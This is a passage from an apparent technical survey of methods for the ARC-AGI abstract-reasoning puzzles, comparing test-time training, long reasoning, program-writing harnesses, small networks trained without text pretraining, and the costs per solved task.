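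For each test puzzle, the same team had the system look up the most similar puzzles in its collection and add them, or pairs from them, to the retraining examples. One might expect this to help if retraining worked mainly by recalling familiar transformations. Across twelve versions, the change in score ranged from a loss of 2.73 points to a gain of 0.94. But the model had already trained on many such puzzles, so it may have had little to gain from seeing them again.

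Retraining may also help the model carry out a rule it has already found. Early language models often miscopied cells or lost track of columns, and practice on grids of the same size and style as the test grid could reduce these errors. The 177-task experiment can't exclude this explanation, because its scores count only exact matches.

The best test would use rules that the model had certainly not practised. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* comes closest, because its synthetic corpus did not exist when NVARC trained its model. Retraining raised the released model's score from 2 to 6 out of 30 on these synthetic tasks, and from 2 to 3 out of 18 on test inputs from 15 real public evaluation tasks.

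One extra success out of 18 is not useful evidence. For the synthetic tasks, the researchers give a 95% interval of 3.3 to 26.7 percentage points for the gain, or one to eight tasks, which makes the result look firmer than it is. If retraining had no real effect and exactly four tasks switched between solved and unsolved, all four would still switch in the same direction about one time in eight.

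Even if the gain is real, the model may only have learned from the demonstrations how to read the colour key that appears in every task in that corpus. It would then be adapting to a new format more than to a new rule. The method also left 24 of the 30 tasks unsolved, which is a poor result for one that is supposed to build a solver for each task.

Some evidence of real adaptation comes from other fields. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-Context Learners* (Gozeten, 2025) applied the method to TabPFN, a model that classifies rows of data in tables. With retraining, the model needed a third to a fifth as many examples. But TabPFN had already been trained specifically to classify rows, which is a narrower problem than finding an unstated rule.

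The two readings may differ only in degree. If a model has practised filling columns and reading colour keys, but never together, retraining it on a puzzle that needs both would involve selecting familiar parts and learning a new combination at the same time. The existing experiments can't separate the two effects, because nobody has a complete list of the rules in NVARC's practice puzzles. A better experiment would start with a model trained on a known list of rules, then compare the gain from retraining on new combinations of those rules with the gain from retraining on rules that share no parts with them. It would also need far more than 30 tasks.

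## Long reasoning and program writing at test time

Test-time training adapts a model to each puzzle by changing its weights. A system can instead keep the weights fixed and let the model write more before it answers. The model can write one or more long chains of reasoning, and it can write a program for the harness to run on the demonstration pairs. The harness is the software that prompts the model, runs its code and stores its notes.

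In 2026, open general-purpose models working offline in these ways scored far above the puzzle-trained systems from 2025. Their results are the main evidence against the claim that training on synthetic tasks is necessary.

### Longer reasoning, and more of it

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it has little room to compare possible rules if it has to give the column-fill answer at once. If it reasons first, each sentence it writes becomes part of its input for the next. It can propose that the cell fills its whole column, look back at pair 1, find that the top cell of the column stays black, and try another rule.

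The amount of reasoning a model does at test time makes a large difference to its scores. The foundation tested Qwen3.8-27B on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks without a time limit, and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* gives the results. Using the same weights each time, the model scored 1.5% with its reasoning switched off, 22.8% at a low effort setting and 42.4% at the highest.

A system can also sample many chains of reasoning for one puzzle and choose among their answers. OpenAI's preview version of o3 worked this way in December 2024, when ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-1 at two settings.

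| Setting | Chains per task | Tokens per semi-private task | Semi-private score | Public evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less computation | 6 | 335,000 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| More computation | 1,024 | 57 million | 87.5% | 91.5% |

Both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per chain, so the extra computation was used for more chains, not longer ones. Using 171 times as many chains raised the semi-private score by about 12 points. ARC Prize does not explain how the system produced its final answers from 1,024 chains.

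Chollet guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, with another model judging which ones look promising, but he labelled this speculation. He also warned that a computer can't run a rule written in English, so a model has to judge whether the rule is right, and that judgement may fail on unfamiliar problems.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks, and gave no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it contributed. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored only 53% on the same hidden tasks. But OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the ARC training either.

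### A column-fill program, run and corrected

If the model writes its rule as a program, the harness can run it on the demonstration pairs, where the correct outputs are known. For column-fill, a model might write these three drafts:

```python
# Draft 1: fits pair 2 only
def transform(grid):
    output = grid.copy()
    row, col = find_coloured_cell(grid)
    output[:, col] = grid[row, col]
    return output

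# Draft 2: fits all three pairs, fails the test
def transform(grid):
    output = grid.copy()
    for colour in (2, 3, 6):
        for row, col in cells_of(grid, colour):
            output[row:, col] = colour
    return output

# Draft 3: fits all three pairs and the test
def transform(grid):
    output = grid.copy()
    row, col = find_coloured_cell(grid)
    output[row:, col] = grid[row, col]
    return output
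```

Draft 1 fills the whole column, so it colours one cell too many in pair 1 and two too many in pair 3. The harness sends those errors back to the model, which changes the program to fill only from the coloured cell downward. Draft 2 reproduces all three outputs but handles only the colours in the demonstrations. The test cell has colour 8, so draft 2 returns the test input unchanged.

Drafts 2 and 3 both solve all three demonstration pairs, so those pairs can't show which draft is right. The harness has to use other clues, such as how many separately written programs give the same test output. The contest allows two answers, so the harness can also submit both outputs, which would solve the task here.

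### From sampling programs to refining them

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt sampled many Python programs per task from GPT-4o and kept the ones that reproduced the demonstrations. GPT-4o did poorly on ARC when it answered directly, but this method needs only a few of the sampled programs to be correct. BARC's program-writing models used the same filter, though Li and colleagues had first trained them on synthetic puzzles.

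At the time, access to the largest models did not give a decisive advantage. ARC Prize (2024) noted that scores on its separate leaderboard for systems using these models rose closely in step with scores in the offline contest, even though the leaderboard's computing budget was a thousand times larger.

SOAR, which took second place in the ARC Prize Foundation's 2025 paper awards, uses a language model to search for programs, then fine-tunes the model on records of that search. According to the foundation, it reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1. Its gains come partly from changes to the model's weights, not only from spending more computation on a fixed model.

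ARC Prize (2025) described 2025 as the "Year of the Refinement Loop". In such a loop, the harness produces a candidate answer, gets feedback on it and tries to produce a better one. The feedback may come from running a program, as with column-fill, or from a model's judgement. Some systems refine the grid itself. Chollet and colleagues describe the second-placed contest entry of 2025, by The ARChitects, as a diffusion model that repeatedly revises its output. A diffusion model of this kind fills in hidden cells over several rounds instead of writing the grid from start to finish.

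Harnesses clearly helped some systems, and The Decoder credits them with most of the progress that left both collections of static puzzles nearly solved. But the best commercial models no longer need them for these puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 without a refinement harness. GPT-5.6 later scored 92.5% in the foundation's standard tests, which by default don't let a model run code, so any trial and error happened within the model's own reasoning.

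### When a program fits the wrong rule

Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, measured what a model gains or loses when it must write a program. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google reasoning model, the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The model wrote twelve answer grids for each test input in one condition and submitted the two most common. In the other, it wrote programs using a purpose-built set of 91 Python functions, and the harness ranked the programs by how many demonstrations they reproduced.

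The model solved 93 tasks by answering directly and 68 with the best program-writing method. Direct answering used slightly more model calls, about 17 per task compared with at most 16, but it also did better when calls were limited. With only one answer per test input, or 1.4 calls per task, it earned credit equivalent to solving about 64 tasks. The program-writing method that matched this score with the fewest calls needed about five per task.

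Finding a program that fitted the demonstrations was rarely the difficulty. The researchers obtained one for 106 of the 120 tasks, so on at least 38 of these the programs reproduced every demonstration and the system still failed the test. With 16 programs per task, the funnel looked like this:

| With 16 programs per task | Tasks out of 120 |
|---|---|
| At least one program fitted every demonstration | 102–106 |
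| At least one of those was also right on the test | 71–72 |
| The system submitted a correct output | 61–64 |

Better selection could recover about ten tasks, but not another thirty or so for which the model never wrote a program that fit the examples and used the right rule.

Part of the loss came from the prescribed functions. Sampled programs in ordinary Python did better at every budget, and adding them cut the number of tasks that only direct answers solved from 28 to 21. Those 28 tasks had larger grids than the tasks both methods solved, and more of them had several test inputs. A program must handle every variation in those inputs, while a model answering directly can treat each input separately. This may explain some of the difference, but the study did not test this explanation.

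Programs are still useful, since seven tasks could be solved only with them. A system can also stop early once it has two programs that fit the examples but give different outputs on the test, which saved up to 49% of the permitted model calls. Stopping at the first program that fit left ten more tasks unsolved, as one would expect if many first programs resemble draft 2.

The researchers also ran an evolutionary search, which alters and recombines the code of existing programs. Starting from two programs written by the model, it solved about nine more tasks without calling the model again. When it started with none, it found no program that fitted all the demonstrations of any task. Search can solve some tasks without a language model, although a model is a far better source of first guesses. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is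 Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33% on the same tasks with no neural network, using hand-built pattern detectors to guide the search.

### The limit of 62,000 tokens

The contest's limit of about 62,000 tokens per test input follows from the speed of the hardware. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Qwen3.8-27B writes about 490 tokens a second across the four processors, or 21 million in a full run, and these are divided among about 340 test inputs in the hidden tasks.

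When the researchers gave the model two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens at each of the 172 public test inputs, 168 of the 344 attempts reached the cap. The harness then cut off the reasoning and made the model answer, and 14 of these answers were right (8%). Of the 176 attempts that finished within the cap, 109 were right (62%). Harder puzzles tend to require longer reasoning, so the interruption is not the only reason for the difference.

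Raising the cap to 88,000 tokens lowered the contest score because many inputs received no answer. The researchers therefore looked for ways to finish more attempts in the same twelve hours. The table shows the semi-private scores of selected runs.

| Weights | Procedure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Low effort | 9.86 |
| Original | Highest effort, two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens | 26.81 |
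| Original | Two attempts of up to 88,000 tokens | 18.89 |
| Fine-tuned | Two attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 28.19 |
| Fine-tuned | Reasoning and answer in one request, faster decoding | 33.61 |
| Fine-tuned | A program after each answer | 37.22 |
| Fine-tuned | Compressed weights, extra repair attempts | 36.25 |
| Fine-tuned | First attempt raised to 48,000 tokens | 37.08 |
| Fine-tuned | First attempt of up to 56,000 for every input, then second attempts of up to 32,000 | 44.03 |

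The fine-tuning used 1,036 of the model's own chains of reasoning on official tasks, selected because they ended in the correct grid. It contributed little. With one attempt of up to 64,000 tokens per input, the fine-tuned model solved 63 of the 172 public inputs and the original solved 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Nearly 16 of the 17 points gained came after the fine-tuning, with no further training. The harness had been sending a second request whenever reasoning reached the cap, so the processors had to read the whole chain again. One improvement put both steps in a single request, which raised the number of attempts completed per hour by 38% in a test. The last change in the table, starting a long first attempt at every puzzle before any second attempt, added almost seven points.

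These are single runs. If they vary as much as NVARC's did, only the final schedule and, barely, the single-request step produce gains that are convincing individually. The total gain is about three times as large as it needs to be to convince by the same standard.

Programs helped because they gave the system a second answer, partly checked against the demonstrations, for few extra tokens. Qwen never wrote Python unprompted in the 344 attempts, so the harness prompted it after each grid to write the rule as a Python function. Of these programs, 98 reproduced every demonstration, and 76 of those were also right on the test. The other 22% failed the test, a lower rate than Gemini's results might suggest, perhaps because Qwen wrote each program after working out an answer. Gemini's pool also included many programs for the same task, which makes it more likely that at least one wrong program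 will fit the demonstrations.

The final score of 44.03 is about the same as the 42.4% that the unmodified model achieved with no time limit. Better scheduling made up for roughly all of the points lost to the contest's time limit.

### Fitting a larger model into the same memory

The same researchers got a better result from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next without fine-tuning it. This model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks (512 in this model) and sends each token to only a few of them. It uses about 6 billion of its 125 billion main weights for each token, so it needs relatively little computation, but all the experts have to be in memory.

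With every expert loaded, the processors had little memory left for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text each attempt has produced. The system could work on only about 19 attempts at once. According to a simulation, it would leave 160 of about 343 test inputs unanswered if it used long reasoning.

The researchers removed the less useful experts. Cutting from 512 to 384 per layer caused no measurable loss of accuracy, with 87 correct attempts out of 246 compared with 78 before. One deeper cut, to 288 experts, worked well for grids, but 91 of the 248 programs the model then wrote on the contest hardware did not compile. Restoring eight experts per layer, chosen mostly because they were active when the model wrote code, reduced these failures from 62 to 9 in a matched test of 165 programs. The final model had 3.6 times as much cache space as the full one.

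| Experts per layer | Main changes | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | Highest effort, first attempts of up to 96,000 tokens | 25.00 |
| 384 | Fewer experts | 32.64 |
| 288 | Fewer experts, fault that cut off long attempts removed | 44.17 |
| 296 | Experts for code restored, clearer prompt, programs shared between a task's test inputs, other changes | 53.33 |
| 296 | Program checker, faster decoding | 54.44 and 55.28 |
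| 296 | Program checker, slightly smaller token limit for most tasks | 56.67 |

The program checker is a tool that the model can use up to twice during its first attempt. After reasoning for up to 80,000 tokens, the model submits a program. The checker runs it on the demonstrations and returns the result for each pair, with the expected and actual grids for up to two failures and a list of wrong cells. For draft 1 of column-fill, it would show the extra coloured cells in pairs 1 and 3.

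In a trial on the 172 public inputs, 87 attempts passed the first check and another 25 passed the second after correction. But correction had little effect on the final score. In simulated contest runs, the system solved 60.47% of the inputs with the checker and 59.88% without it. The table shows a gain of one to three points, though the runs also differed in decoding speed.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from giving the model enough tokens to reason. At 48,000 tokens per attempt, Flash-Next did no better than the fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on a panel of 82 mostly difficult inputs. At 96,000 tokens, Flash-Next solved an average of 26 over three runs, while the smaller Qwen model solved 13 in its only run.

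### The coding agents of 2026

Frieder scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, about 30 points more than *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, with the same Flash-Next model, hidden tasks, hardware and time limit. The gap shows how much a score depends on the system around a model.

In Frieder's system, several agents work on a puzzle independently in separate workspaces. Each agent is a copy of the model that can write files, run code and choose what to try next, and each builds and tests its own program. Another stage, the refiner, then inspects the solutions and revises the candidate outputs. On column-fill, one agent might produce draft 2 and another draft 3, and the refiner could detect that draft 2 lists the colours for no good reason. The refiner does more than a checker that only reports whether the demonstrations match.

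The system also needed a lot of engineering to run on the contest hardware. It removes some experts, stores the rest at three bits per weight, and keeps part of the working memory off the graphics processors. A small extra model, trained on records of the agents' work, drafts tokens ahead of the main model to speed up generation. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than a single component.

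Some of those choices involved training. The team trained the compressed model to imitate the original, to reduce the loss of accuracy. One selected submission used further training on recorded runs, through reinforcement learning, which favours steps that led to better results. It is unclear whether that submission scored 87.22, or which puzzles the recorded runs came from. If those puzzles included generated ones, the system had some synthetic-task training after all.

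Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the contest with 91.25% on the private set, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs came second. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes how Chen trained the system. Faisal credits the year's progress generally to symbolic reasoning and adaptation at test time, which would fit a coding agent, test-time training or both. Chen's score is therefore not yet evidence about synthetic tasks. Frieder's entry and Chen's may also come from overlapping teams, so they may not be independent successes.

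### Whether synthetic-task training is necessary

In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, the specialised model from NVARC, the best specialised system of 2025, averaged 33.06 at best despite its puzzle training. Flash-Next scored 56.67 on the same hidden tasks and hardware, although the researchers never trained it on puzzles. They did use ARC tasks to decide which experts to keep, but this only removed parts of the model. An entrant therefore did not need synthetic-task training to beat NVARC by a wide margin.

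The researchers also tried training Qwen3.8-27B on synthetic tasks. They first trained it to write answers without reasoning, using 37,201 examples, of which 36,000 were synthetic. It scored 2.08% on the semi-private set, barely above the original model's 1.5% with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on raised the original model's score by about 41 points.

Other versions kept the reasoning. In one, the training data included ready-made explanations of 1,000 synthetic tasks, placed where the model would normally reason. This version solved 9 of the 172 public inputs, compared with 37 in the same test for the version trained only on its own correct reasoning. It began 149 of its attempts with a summary of the solution, and all 149 were wrong. It seems to have learned to state a rule without first looking for one. Another version, with the explanations placed after the reasoning, solved 43 inputs,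 compared with 51 for its baseline.

These failures are stronger evidence against the training format than against synthetic puzzles in general. The puzzles came from the same generators whose tasks had not helped NVARC's model. A reasoning model might benefit from better puzzles if it could solve them in its own way, but the experiments give no evidence that a lack of synthetic practice limited Qwen3.8-27B.

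The main uncertainty is what the Qwen models had learned before anyone entered them in the contest. Although the entrants did no puzzle training themselves, Alibaba, which developed the models, may have included ARC-like puzzles in the original training. Several large collections of such puzzles were freely available.

Qwen3.8-27B's score of 1.5% with reasoning off suggests that its developer didn't train it on large numbers of puzzles followed directly by their answers, since such training should have raised that score. BARC's direct-answer model, less than a third of the size, solved 29% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks after training of this kind, although those tasks are easier. The low score doesn't rule out reinforcement learning on grid puzzles in which the model reasons first, because the benefit might appear only when reasoning is on. To settle the matter, someone would have to train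 a strong reasoning model on fully documented data without grid puzzles and then test it on ARC.

The value of training on synthetic puzzles also depends on how much computation a model can do during the test. NVARC's team relied on puzzles generated in advance because the contest left no time for long reasoning. A year later, entrants could run a stronger open model for tens of thousands of tokens per puzzle within the same limit. A four-billion-parameter model that writes grids directly may still need extensive puzzle training, but it is much harder to argue that language models in general do.

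## What solvers achieve without pretraining on text

Outsiders don't know which puzzles were in the Qwen models' training data. Some researchers have avoided this problem by starting with a randomly initialized network, or with no network at all, so that they know exactly what went into the system. These systems aren't trained on prose or code, and most don't use invented puzzles either.

Solvers that weren't pretrained on text are useful as experimental controls, because a puzzle that one of them solves can't require such pretraining. But each solver has something else in its place, usually hand-built knowledge about grids or extra training on the test puzzles' demonstration pairs.

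### One puzzle and no other data

Of these solvers, CompressARC (Liao and Gu, 2025, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*) goes furthest in removing pretraining. It trains a new network for each puzzle, using only that puzzle. The network has 76,000 weights, while NVARC's model has about 50,000 times as many.

The method relies on minimum description length, which favours the shortest program that reproduces the data. Suppose a program has to print every grid in the column-fill task but may put anything in the missing test output. A program that stored the position and colour of each coloured cell, plus the rule "fill downward", would be shorter than one that listed every cell. It would also print the correct test output, because making an exception for the test grid would lengthen it.

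Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Liao and Gu use a network as the program. It turns a block of random numbers, *z*, into a complete set of grids. Training adjusts the network's weights and the distribution of *z*, which has mean *μ* and covariance *Σ*, to reduce

KL(*N*(*μ*, *Σ*) ‖ *N*(0, *I*)) + cross-entropy(predicted grids, known grids).

The first term approximates the number of bits needed to specify *z*, which holds information particular to the puzzle. The second term approximates the number of bits needed to correct the network's mistakes in the known grids. The test output isn't known, so it adds nothing to the second term, and the network fills it in with whatever follows from the shortest description of the known grids.

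After 2,000 training steps per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 34.75% of the training tasks. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

One puzzle the network solved suggests that it can find a real rule. The grid consists of boxes, and each box's colour depends on which side of the grid it is on. After training, four parts of *z* contained nearly all of its information. These parts held the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table matching colours to directions.

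CompressARC still has a lot of built-in knowledge. Its network is designed to treat rotations, reflections, recolourings and reordered pairs alike, so it doesn't need transformed copies. It also has built-in operations, such as shifting a grid by one cell and taking a running maximum in one direction. Column-fill is almost a single built-in operation, because if the coloured cell is marked 1 and every other cell 0, a running maximum down each column marks exactly the cells to fill.

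Liao and Gu used the official training puzzles to help design these operations, but the network never trains on them. For comparison, they trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, on each puzzle's demonstrations alone. It solved 0.75% of the evaluation tasks, or three out of 400. The two networks differ in both architecture and training objective, so we can't determine from this comparison how much each contributes.

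### A learned label in place of the demonstrations

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) trains on many puzzles but still uses no text. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 with 27 million weights. OpenAI's o3-mini, a much larger reasoning model, scored 34.5% at its high setting.

Wang and colleagues describe the training set as about 1,000 examples. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model trained on 960 tasks, each in up to about 1,000 transformed versions. These were 400 official training tasks, 160 tasks from ConceptARC and the 400 evaluation tasks on which the model would be scored. The model saw only the demonstration pairs from the evaluation tasks, so the test answers did not leak. Training on those pairs is a form of test-time training, but it starts from random weights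 and covers all the evaluation tasks at once.

For column-fill, the procedure works like this:

1. The system makes transformed versions of the task and gives each version a label, which is a list of adjustable numbers.
2. Each training example is a single pair. The network receives the input grid of pair 1 and the label, and has to produce the output grid. Pairs 2 and 3 are separate examples with the same label.
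3. Training adjusts both the network's weights and the numbers in the label. All three pairs share the label, so its numbers come to stand for something like "fill downward".
4. At test time, the network receives the test input and the label, but no demonstrations. The system does this for every version, reverses the transformations and submits the two most common answers.

HRM must train on a new puzzle before attempting it, because the puzzle has no label until then, whereas a language model can attempt the puzzle as soon as the demonstrations are in its prompt.

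The labels also add many weights that the headline figure leaves out. If each label has 512 numbers, the width of the network, then 960 tasks in 1,000 versions each need about 490 million weights. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, Mithil Vakde (mvakde) makes the same point about a later model with the same kind of labels and conservatively estimates its total at more than 300 million weights.

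### Architecture or training procedure

Wang and colleagues credit HRM's results to its design, which they based on ideas about the brain. It has two connected modules. One handles details and updates quickly, while the other is meant to plan and updates only after the first has taken several steps.

An outer loop runs these modules for up to 16 rounds. In each round, the network continues from its previous internal state and produces a new answer. During training, it receives a correction in every round. ARC Prize changed one part of the system at a time to find what produced the score.

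| Change to HRM | Result on public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with the same number of weights | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two rounds instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight rounds instead of one | About twice the score |
| One round at test time, after training with up to 16 | More than 15 points above training with one |
| Training on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations only | 31%, compared with 41% |
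| 300 transformed versions per task instead of 1,000 | Close to the best score |

Most of the score came from the training procedure, and the two-module design added little. The transformer might have done even better with tuning, since it used less computation and ARC Prize did not adjust its settings. The rounds mattered mainly during training, which suggests that they helped the network learn better weights more than they helped it revise its answers on the test.

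*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* later found a smaller benefit from repeated computation than ARC Prize had. A network with no recursion scored 33.5%, compared with 40.3% for HRM, whereas ARC Prize's single-round version scored about half as much as the full system. The value of the outer loop therefore seems to depend on other details of training.

The 31% result is the most useful for judging what the system needs. HRM kept about three quarters of its score when ARC Prize removed the 560 other tasks and left only the demonstrations of the test puzzles and their transformed copies.

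HRM also did reasonably well on the hidden tasks in the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set, scoring 32% even though that set is harder than the public one. It scored only 2% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set.

### Simpler networks with similar scores

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has seven million weights, not counting the labels, and keeps a draft answer and a separate block of working numbers. In each round, it goes through this cycle three times, updating the working numbers six times and then using them to revise the draft. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40% and 5% for HRM.

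Part of the improvement probably came from how TRM trains. HRM sends corrections back through only the last steps of its computation, while TRM sends them through a whole cycle. This change alone raised accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4% on a set of difficult Sudoku puzzles. Roye-Azar and colleagues attribute TRM's ARC results more to its task labels and test-time computation than to deep internal reasoning.

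Vakde's own system gives further reason to doubt that recursion is essential. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an ordinary transformer that starts from random weights and almost matches TRM. An earlier version with four layers and 28 million weights scored 27.5%. The newer one has eight layers and was trained on more varied data with better methods. Like HRM, it trains on the test tasks' demonstration pairs, but it gives all transformed versions of a task the same label.

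It also gives each cell three coordinates: its row, its column, and whether it belongs to the input or the output. Vertical neighbours therefore stay next to each other. When Vakde switched to one-dimensional positions, the score fell from 44% to 24%. This supports the earlier evidence that writing a grid as a line of text makes the puzzles harder, at least for a network that learns from little data.

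Removing the labels also lowered the score to 24%. The network then receives a test input with no demonstrations or other indication of which rule applies. The score probably stayed well above zero because many puzzles look distinctive enough for the network to match the input alone to its set of training pairs.

Recursive networks still score highest among solvers trained only on ARC data. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* reports 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.67% on ARC-AGI-2 for a network with 13.6 million weights. The researchers improved training mainly by keeping the network's repeated updates stable. They also found that separate fast and slow modules had no consistent advantage over a single shared module.

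### Training on one puzzle at a time

HRM, TRM and Vakde's transformer train on all the test puzzles together, so the demonstrations of one puzzle may help with another. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) prevented this by resetting the network after each puzzle. They tested TRM and VARC, the 18-million-weight network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, without synthetic examples.

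Three more results of this kind come from Vakde and from Liao and Gu. The scores below are on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, for networks that started from random weights and trained on one puzzle.

| Network | Score |
|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.75% |
| TRM | 19.63% |
| CompressARC | 20% |
| Vakde's transformer | 20% |
| VARC | 35.50% |

When Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck first trained the networks on the 400 official training tasks, TRM's best score rose to 37.50% and VARC's to 40.00%. TRM needed practice on other puzzles much more than VARC did. VARC treats the grid as an image, which gives it a two-dimensional layout from the start. CompressARC scored lower, even though it has much more specialised knowledge of the puzzles built in.

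VARC needed a great deal of repetition. In its best run without earlier training, it trained on about 300,000 examples for a typical puzzle, all drawn from 1,001 versions of the same three or so demonstration pairs. With one twentieth as many examples, it scored only 16.13%. Each figure comes from one run, but the difference is far too large to attribute to ordinary variation.

The contest hides its tasks until the run begins, so adapting an already trained network is more practical than training a new one. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes a TRM that scored 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. After further training on the contest's unseen tasks, it scored 6.67% on the semi-private set. Updating all the weights worked better than updating only the labels, so a new label was apparently not always enough to express a new rule.

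### A search program with no network

AlexNot, by Case and Danger, uses no neural networks. It uses evolutionary search to find programs that describe the demonstrations briefly and accurately. For column-fill, it would rank "extend the coloured cell downward" above a program that listed every output cell. The pattern detectors that guide the search use basic concepts from Chollet's list of presupposed knowledge.

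Its score on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, 16 out of 120, is higher than HRM's or TRM's. Some of these puzzles can therefore be solved without training if people supply suitable concepts. However, anyone designing such detectors can look at the public tasks, so a score on hidden tasks would be stronger evidence.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is only about 2.6 points above the average that *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports for NVARC's released model, so the gain is encouraging but could be due to chance.

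### The gap to language models

One small network appears to have done much better on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard. This is slightly above the best average for NVARC's model, which has more than fifty times as many weights.

Faisal doesn't name the model's developers or describe its training data. "From scratch" normally means that training began with random weights, so the developers probably didn't start from an existing language model, but they may have used synthetic puzzles. The score is therefore evidence that a system can match the 2025 winner without pretraining on text, but we can't infer much from it about whether synthetic tasks are necessary.

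Results from similar networks suggest that synthetic training helps. Generated examples doubled the score of Zhao and colleagues' small network on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training + Re-ARC* reports that TRM's score rose from about 8% to about 15% after re-ARC examples were added. That version also trained for twice as long, which may explain part of the gain.

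Training on synthetic puzzles doesn't guarantee a high score, though. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model with 150 million weights that trained on re-ARC, ARC-Heavy and other collections and scored 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. HRM did better without any of these collections, probably because it trained on the test tasks' demonstrations.

The table compares the main systems. ARC-AGI-1 scores are for the public evaluation set.

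| System | Weights, excluding labels | Training tasks | Transformed versions per task | Hand-built knowledge | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | One test task | None | Symmetries and grid operations | 20% | About 4% |
| VARC, one puzzle at a time | 18 million | One test task | 1,001 | Transformations, image layout | 35.5% | – |
| HRM | 27 million | 960, including test tasks | About 1,000 | Transformations | 40.3% | 2%, semi-private |
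| TRM | 7 million | ARC and ConceptARC, including test tasks | About 1,000 | Transformations | 45% | 8%, public |
| Vakde's transformer | 28 million in first version | ARC and ConceptARC, including test tasks | 800 in first version | Transformations, grid coordinates | 44% | 7% |
| Network in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* | 13.6 million | ARC and ConceptARC, including test tasks | About 1,000 | Transformations, links between nearby cells | 59.5% | 11.67%, public |
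| 76-million-weight model | 76 million | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | – | 35.69%, semi-private |
| AlexNot | None | None | None | Pattern detectors | – | 13.33%, public |

The best result without text or synthetic tasks is also from Zhao and colleagues, whose network scored 62.7% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks before they added generated examples. About three fifths of those tasks can therefore be solved without either kind of data, provided the system can train on official tasks, the test puzzles' demonstrations and transformed copies of both. The share would probably be lower on the harder hidden tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, the share is less than a fifth.

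These two results are about 36 and 77 points below GPT-6.2's, although GPT-6.2's scores are on semi-private tasks. On the contest's public leaderboard, where systems attempt the same hidden tasks, Frieder scored more than 51 points above the 76-million-weight model.

Pretraining on text can't account for the whole gap. The language models are also hundreds or thousands of times larger, and they can reason at length or write and test programs, while the small networks mostly produce a grid directly. Separating these effects would require training a much larger network only on grids and giving it a comparable amount of computation for each puzzle.

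## What the approach costs

All the methods described so far improve accuracy by using more computation, some of it before the test and some during it. The prices people quote for ARC scores usually cover only the computation during the test.

### Five costs and one formula

The full bill for a solved puzzle has five entries.

| Entry | How often someone pays it | Included in ARC Prize's cost per task |
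|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Once per model | No, except through retail prices |
| Generating synthetic tasks | Once per collection | No, except through retail prices |
| Fine-tuning on those tasks | Once per model | No, except through retail prices |
| Test-time training | For every puzzle | Yes |
| Inference | For every puzzle | Yes |

ARC Prize limits running costs to $10,000 for systems submitted for verification, but it sets no limit on the computing power or money used to pretrain the models behind them. It prices commercial models at public retail rates, usually per million tokens. These rates may include profit and some recovery of the developer's training costs, or they may be set below cost to attract customers.

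The first three entries are fixed costs, which are spread over every task the system serves. The last two are running costs. Together they give

cost per solved task = (*F*/*N* + *c*) / *a*,

where *F* is the total fixed cost, *N* the number of tasks served, *c* the running cost per task and *a* the accuracy.

Suppose a team spends $10,000 on generating puzzles and fine-tuning a model. The $10,000 is invented, but let the system run at $0.20 per task and solve 24% of tasks, as NVARC's did in the 2025 contest. If it serves only the contest's 240 hidden tasks, each solved task costs

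(10,000/240 + 0.20) / 0.24 ≈ $174.

If it serves a million similar tasks, each solved task costs

(10,000/1,000,000 + 0.20) / 0.24 ≈ $0.88.

Without the fixed cost, the cost per task is $0.83. The usual cost per task is therefore close to the full cost for a widely used system, but far below it for a system built for a single contest.

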